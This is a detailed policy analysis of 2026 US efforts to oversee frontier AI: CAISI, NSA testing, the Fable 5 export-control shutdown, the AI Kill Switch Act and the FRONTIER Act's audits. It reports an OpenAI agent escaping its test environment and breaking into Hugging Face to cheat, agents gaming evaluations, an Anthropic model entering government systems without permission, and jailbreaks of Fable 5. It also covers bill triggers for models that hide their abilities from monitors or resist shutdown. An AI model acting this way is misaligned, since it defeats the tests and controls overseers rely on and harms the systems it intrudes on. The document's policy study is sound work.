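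Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, was also CAISI's acting director. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials said CAISI's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The story also puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

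Members of Congress who worry about China came to CAISI's defence. On 30 June Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again. He praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that American companies could avoid them, and argued that published research helps American developers and independent testers (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, wrote to Lutnick about the missing director and the end of CAISI's reports on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). Both men were defending an institution that safety advocates also value, and both relied heavily on its findings about China.

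The halt seems to have had at least one exception. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the first reports of the halt. If CAISI is allowed to publish on Chinese models but not American ones, hawks will get much of what they want from it, but safety advocates will learn nothing from it about the models that worry them most.

Section 102 of the Obernolte–Trahan draft offers a remedy. It would establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100 million a year, which is ten times its present budget and somewhat more than Britain spends. It would also move CAISI out of NIST and let it write binding rules, including those for the draft's outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would appoint the director. The statute would therefore make CAISI harder to abolish, but a secretary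 could still choose a director who would keep it quiet.

### The NSA's testing programme

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a separate programme for models that are good at hacking. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed about who should evaluate models. The spy agencies largely won, since the order has the NSA's director choose the models even though the Commerce Department was already running its own voluntary programme.

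There are good reasons to choose the NSA. It knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency, and it can compare a model's methods with those of foreign intelligence services without publishing either.

The order gave officials 60 days to set up the programme. Developers can lend the government a model for up to 30 days, ask whether a model they are still building is covered, and help choose the trusted partners that get early access. They cannot opt out of an NSA assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026), though in practice that matters mainly after release, when the agency can obtain a model like any other customer.

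Officials say they met the deadline. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the gaps. The programme has reached the fourth stage of the ladder because it is a binding instruction to agencies. However, the order provides no money, and nobody outside government can tell whether the testing has begun.

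One term did become public. The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. On the same day, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers, it can restrict access or switch the model off. It cannot recall weights already downloaded, so testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, since a month's delay could send users to Chinese open models.

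### Military AI in the defence bills

Congress has used the yearly defence bill to build the Pentagon's capacity to test, use and secure AI. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a team to assess the AI models that the department uses, and a committee to study systems more advanced than any that exist. It also requires security standards for companies that develop or host the department's AI, and it bars DeepSeek's models from the department's systems. None of these provisions limits what the armed forces may do with a model once they have approved it.

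The committee on future systems is a small success for safety advocates because it makes somebody in the Pentagon responsible for thinking about AI that does not exist yet. It can advise but has no power over developers.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate defense authorization bills for 2027 as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Their technology provisions mostly adjust how the Pentagon buys things. They would restrict some suppliers and create frameworks for judging supply-chain risks. The Senate bill would also impose many reporting requirements and restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could use the same methods to enforce limits on military AI.

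### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Without such limits in law, the rules on military use depend largely on contracts, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on one. During renegotiations, the Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove its models from military work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still going on in late August.

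A hawk can reasonably argue, in the Pentagon's defense, that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier that can forbid a use mid-war is a liability. A safety advocate can answer that few laws address the use of AI in surveillance or weapons, so "all lawful purposes" permits many uses that Congress has never considered. Anthropic also knows better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes. An advocate who fears loss of control has a particular reason to keep weapons away from systems that nobody can yet fully supervise.

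The blacklisting was a poor way to pursue even the hawks' aims. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, obtained exceptions and kept using Anthropic's models. In April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA is responsible for defending civilian networks, where the owners of power stations and hospitals could have used the help. In June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the administration applied export controls to it.

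A national security directive issued that month told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and to buy from several suppliers. This protects the armed forces if one company fails or refuses, but it also makes a company's refusal less effective. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A developer's principles cannot replace a law if another laboratory will accept the terms it rejects.

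If Transformer is right about why Burns lost his job, the dispute over how the government may use AI also damaged oversight, because the government lost the person it had chosen to test AI.

### Can capacity built for security serve safety later?

Safety advocates who accept security-minded institutions often hope to use them for other purposes later. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argues that federal agencies should start building expertise now, before anyone knows exactly which rules they will have to enforce. Bullock reasons that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need serious regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing to carry out, and agencies cannot acquire the necessary expertise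 in a matter of months.

The June order on Anthropic's models supports the point about time. According to Bullock, the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise with legal powers designed for other things. His argument does not establish that people hired to look for hackers and spies will be useful when the danger is the model itself.

Some of CAISI's security work should also help with other AI risks. An agreement that lets CAISI test an unreleased model for hacking ability also gives government scientists access to the model, and they could run other tests if they had permission. CAISI has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which it needs to understand to measure hacking ability correctly. The findings are also relevant to loss of control, since an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July to cheat.

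Protection against theft survives best. The priorities Gekker and colleagues list include studying how an AI system might attack the computers that host it, and barriers that provably stop anyone from moving model weights out without permission. Such a barrier would obstruct both a foreign spy and a model trying to copy itself to another machine.

The NSA's benchmarks are less adaptable because they measure only hacking. To find out whether a model deceives its developer, officials would have to design new tests and be instructed to use them.

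Secrecy makes the transfer harder for Congress as well as outside researchers. Members cannot easily judge whether a programme deserves more money if they know little about it. In August several Senate Democrats had to write to the administration to ask about its policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Most of this secrecy is unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a rough threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Without helping attackers, officials could also publish how many models they have tested and how often they asked for changes.

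The NSA's other work creates a risk of mission drift. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it may see a model that alarms the Treasury as an excellent tool. The order requires protections on how the government uses the models it borrows, but it does not specify whether the NSA may use one for its own operations during those 30 days. If it may, its testers will be judging a product that their colleagues are eager to have. Even if the testers are honest, that is a reason to have another agency check the results. CAISI would be the obvious choice if it had more money and could publish.

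Bullock acknowledges that his argument depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety. But he argues that even an ineffective regime would leave useful legal powers in place for when an incident changes minds. This is reasonable for a statute but less so for an institution without one, because the White House needed no vote in Congress to remove CAISI's director or suppress its reports. The Associated Press reports that some people hope working closely with the White House will bring CAISI prominence and money, which it might do for as long as the president is interested.

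A capable executive branch can also misuse the capabilities it builds. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that officials acting in secret could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but the published order would not prevent this. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests already undermine trust in its oversight.

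If Congress takes up section 102 again, it could reduce this dependence at little cost by giving the director a fixed term and a legal duty to publish. Those two provisions might do more for safety than the extra $90 million, although CAISI can hardly test every frontier model properly with its current funding.

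## Power to stop a model: the June 2026 Fable 5 order

CAISI can find a dangerous ability in a model but has no power to keep that model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department kept an American model off the market through controls that lasted 18 days. It used a law meant to keep American technology away from foreign rivals.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a user who slipped slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.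 A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

On launch day, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that within a few hours his team had built a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes allowed attacks with several steps. But the report that alarmed officials in Washington apparently came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.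 S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

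Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

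More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to relent, since defenders had lost a tool too. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had been using the tool for vital research. Fable 5 remained unavailable, but on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

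Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of interrupting more ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

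- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access and to support them with staff and computing power.

The Amazon report looks like weak grounds for the order. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the report as well short of the cutting edge. If a Chinese model could write the same exploit, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese spies did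 little to deny them this capability. The British jailbreak was more worrying, but no official has publicly given it as the reason for the order.

### How export law reached a chatbot

BIS usually controls an export by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. By contrast, Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners worldwide.

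The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to Canada.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had apparently never used. A separate regulation allows is-informed letters when an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

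The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because existing law did not seem to cover remote access.

The department's best reply is probably that remote access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules on "deemed exports", which are releases to foreigners inside the United States, cover the source code that programmers write but exclude object code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.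 By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a deemed export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better theory. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But this theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the letter also blocked harmless ones, such as helping a Canadian tidy up a spreadsheet. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

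The procedure was also doubtful. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler told the House in July that there had been no interagency review and that such a letter did not need one.

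Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The November rule on remote access avoided that question by controlling chip exports instead.

### Does an 18-day shutdown count as survival?

The order went from a letter to enforcement on the six-stage ladder in a few hours. A power to stop models is meant to be used before harm spreads, and in one sense the order did that. A developer withdrew a model that officials thought dangerous, strengthened its safeguards and put it back on sale. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that this should not work, because export controls need a physical chokepoint and software lacks one. That objection is much stronger for open-weight models than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers,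 which are a physical chokepoint.

The order also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary testing programme. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the programme was still formally voluntary. After Lutnick's letter, however, a developer would be unwise to treat it as entirely optional. Safety advocates had wanted the government to have this kind of leverage.

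Nobody outside the government knows what standard Fable 5 failed or what it later met. The four House members asked for the criteria and asked whether other models had the same abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities and stayed on sale. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The order may have been an honest emergency measure, but without a published standard Anthropic could not show otherwise. If Reuters's source is right, officials also reversed their own approval within three days.

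The order also affected Americans somewhat by accident. Lutnick had barred only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that verified citizenship could obey the same order while still serving every American, including criminals, and its American staff could keep using the model. Export law is even less useful against loss of control, which may involve no foreign customer whose access a licensing officer could refuse.

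The June order is better counted as a demonstration that the government could stop a hosted model overnight than as a surviving safety measure. In July, all that remained were one company's promises, including some about future models, and Lutnick's threat to act again, both of which a later secretary could ignore.

The hawks also don't seem to have a consistent policy. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was allowing sales of advanced chips to China. The shutdown even hurt American influence, because French politicians cited it as a reason to buy from Mistral, a French developer.

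### The kill-switch bill

Even Anthropic wants the government to have this kind of power. Shortly before the letter, Amodei proposed letting officials block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) lists the four risks he named: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. After the shutdown, Anthropic objected to the process and repeated its support for a statutory power.

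On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on the Select Committee, introduced a different version in the House. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. It would apply to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to build.

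| | June letter | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A listed incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals | Depends on the order, up to everyone |
| Ways to object | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; review by a federal appeals court |
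| Disclosure | Private letter | Report to Congress |

The order would stay in force during an appeal. A developer that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, which a company valued at more than $900 billion could afford. The attorney general could also go to court to make the developer comply.

Four kinds of incident would allow an order, if they happened outside structured testing:

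- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- loss of control, which means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions.

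Jailbreaks are not on the list, so a person who tricks a model into writing an exploit does not trigger the act unless the resulting damage reaches the second threshold. Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 affair, in which the department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent. On the public facts, however, the bill would not have authorised the Fable 5 order.

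It fits the OpenAI case better, though not perfectly. The agent was taking a test when it escaped, so OpenAI could claim the exception for structured testing. The government could answer that the exception ended when the agent escaped. The bill may also not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, because it defines covered developers as those that offer the technology to others, though the department could fix that by rule.

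An order can come only after an incident, but the third and fourth triggers require no damage, so officials could still act early if they noticed the behaviour. The homeland security secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which did not have access to Mythos in April. CISA would need CAISI's help to judge whether a model was hiding something, but the bill gives CAISI no role by name.

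The named supporters are nearly all safety advocates, including ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. None of the hawkish groups behind the chip bills is among them, but several supporters used the hawks' language. For example, Connor Leahy of ControlAI said the government must be able to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security".

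Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The official House record shows that the bill was introduced as H.R. 9917 and lists no later version, so it remains at the first stage of the ladder. The SAFE AI Act, a broader discussion draft, would also give the government emergency powers.

The hawks' legislation could make a second Fable 5 order easier to defend. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of anything already under export control. That would remove the main legal objection to the June letter, though the government would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. In early December it was unclear whether the cloud-access language in the OVERWATCH Act covered models or only chips.

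## Mandatory evaluations and audits of frontier models

The June order kept Fable 5 off the market, and there was no published test that Anthropic could have passed to release it. A law on evaluations would tell developers in advance what officials check and what happens when a model does badly. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws, but none had been enacted by early December 2026. The closest thing to a national audit requirement was a promise by six companies to hire auditors by the end of the year.

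An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks its developer. Their results can differ because a developer may handle a dangerous model very carefully or a harmless one carelessly.

### Four choices in a testing law

Congress has to decide which dangers the tests cover. A misuse test might check whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A loss-of-control test might check whether a model tries to escape an isolated computer when doing so would help it finish a task. Security hawks and safety advocates both want misuse tests. Safety advocates also want loss-of-control tests, but it is much less clear how many hawks do.

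Loss of control is also harder to measure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law line by line and found that it relied on measurements nobody has agreed on. Cyber and biological tests lack agreed methods too, but a tester can see whether an attack worked. In a test for loss of control, a model that detects the test may behave well only until it ends.

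Safety advocates say testing must be compulsory. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and its allies complained that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow. Security hawks have no common position, but some of Trump's supporters agree with the advocates. In June 2026 Humans First organised an open letter asking the president to order compulsory testing of the most capable models before release, with government audits similar to those for aircraft and nuclear technology. According to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*, the signers included Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon and Humans First's own Amy Kremer. Steinhauser signed too, as did Jason Van Beek, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risks. The letter was a joint request from populists and safety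 advocates, but Trump's order that month made testing voluntary.

The testers could be civil servants or private firms. A government agency has classified intelligence about how adversaries attack, which should appeal to hawks, and it does not depend on fees from developers. Khan adds that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since it would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Private firms could recruit engineers who have left the laboratories, and could change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. The ARI letter insists that the government set the standards but leaves open who does the testing, so the two camps have little reason to disagree about that.

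Hawks and safety advocates are more likely to disagree about what follows a bad result. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to test models before release, but CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Hawks have little reason to oppose an advisory test, but a blocking test could keep an American model off the market while its Chinese rival stays on sale, so they will want to know exactly which results would justify blocking a release.

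### Bills from before the breach

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act is an early example of how a hawk might design a testing law. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the bill in the U.S. Senate in 2024. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models and advanced chips. The sponsors were concerned about misuse, meaning help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

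In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models to the Energy Department before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with secret and dangerous work. The bill also covers risks beyond weapons, listing loss of control and scheming by a model against its operators among the incidents that the programme should study. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only participation and sets no score that a model has to reach.

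The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, relied on private firms for audits. CAISI would license these "independent verification organizations", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft's duty to publish a safety framework closely followed existing state laws, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so the largest developers already knew much of what it would involve.

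Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper notes. Safety groups objected to its preemption of state laws. In March, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, although Trump's position on testing models had softened since then.

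### What the Hugging Face breach changed

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. News of the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face had come out that week.

Houchin cited the news in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that such an incident should not stay behind closed doors and that America needed guardrails as well as innovation to "stay ahead of our adversaries". She was using a hawk's argument to support rules on American laboratories, although no adversary was involved in the accident.

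The breach gave the sponsors a better argument, but it probably did not shape the bill much. The bill is dated 22 July, and Steinhauser had already praised the June draft for its attention to loss of control. The breach's effect on later requests is clearer. In August, Subramanyam pushed for a September committee markup and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

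Pressure grew in September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their own products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In their letter, first obtained by Solender (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), the senators blamed "rogue AI agent swarms" for recent break-ins and said that evaluations run by industry were not enough.

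The people who decide when bills get a vote were less persuaded. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not "smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. The breach seems to have influenced individual legislators considerably without changing the legislative calendar.

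### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one. The thresholds are based on revenue and AI development spending over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
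| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending | A published safety framework; a yearly audit of whether the developer follows it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending | Continuing assessment of whether the framework is good enough |

The auditor of a large developer checks only whether the developer keeps its promises, while the verifier who assesses a very large developer also judges whether those promises are adequate. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for biological weapons once a year, but releases a new model every month. An auditor would have to pass the developer if it ran the yearly test, but a verifier could object that eleven models a year go untested.

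King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but has found a gap in these tiers. A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large, so a laboratory that spent well over $10 billion but had nothing to sell yet would not qualify. The gap is wider than he suggests, because a laboratory with no revenue would not count as large either and so would face no audit. King also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold that cannot be lowered would miss more and more frontier models.

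Verifiers apply a loose standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires enough risk mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier expected a medical model to save 5,000 lives and saw a 1% chance that it would cause a disaster that killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, so the model could pass. Few people would accept a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths from a new power station, whatever its benefits.

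Each very large developer would choose its own verifier. King argues that competition will reward good verifiers because no developer wants one known to be slow or incompetent, but developers may also avoid strict ones. The bill tries to address this by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. That would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. Verifiers must also show that they are independent of the AI industry, which may be difficult for firms whose only possible clients are a handful of AI companies.

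FRONTIER's emergency power goes beyond anything in the audits. A verifier's bad result would usually start a correction, and a model could be stopped only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

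After the July breach, OpenAI would probably have had to report the model's escape, because the bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The bill does not define the term, so OpenAI might have disputed whether it applied. The commerce secretary probably could not have issued an emergency order, which requires a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a website to cheat on a test falls far below that threshold, unless officials could show that the same model was about to do something much worse.

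A new under secretary of commerce would run all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries need, and that the bill never mentions CAISI. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have a year before their first audit. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the first required audits might not have happened until the end of 2027.

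Safety advocates liked FRONTIER much better than the June draft, partly because it displaced fewer state laws. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### Senate talks and a voluntary accord

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, held talks with two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and Senate Majority Leader John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, said the negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe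 models.

Advocates had wanted a power to block releases, and Republican leaders were at least discussing one. But on 16 September the ARI letter set conditions that the reported draft could not meet. Its signers, who included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wanted binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They called this the minimum they would expect. Senators may have had other reasons for not finishing a bill, including Trump's hostility, but the groups that most wanted federal testing were prepared to refuse it without these conditions.

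Meanwhile, Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January.

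Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reports that it has no penalties for missing a date. Each company hires its own auditor. These terms don't meet ARI's conditions, and because companies can drop their promises without consequences, the accord has not reached the binding stage of the ladder. The accord could still make a later law easier to pass, because audit firms would gain staff and experience and the six companies would already be paying for the work. Security officials have a large role even in this voluntary accord, since Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

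Incident reporting may have gone further. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 October the administration required AI companies to report security incidents, after an Anthropic model entered government systems without permission. The administration had not specified penalties or said how it would enforce the rule, so this would be weak law even if the report is right.

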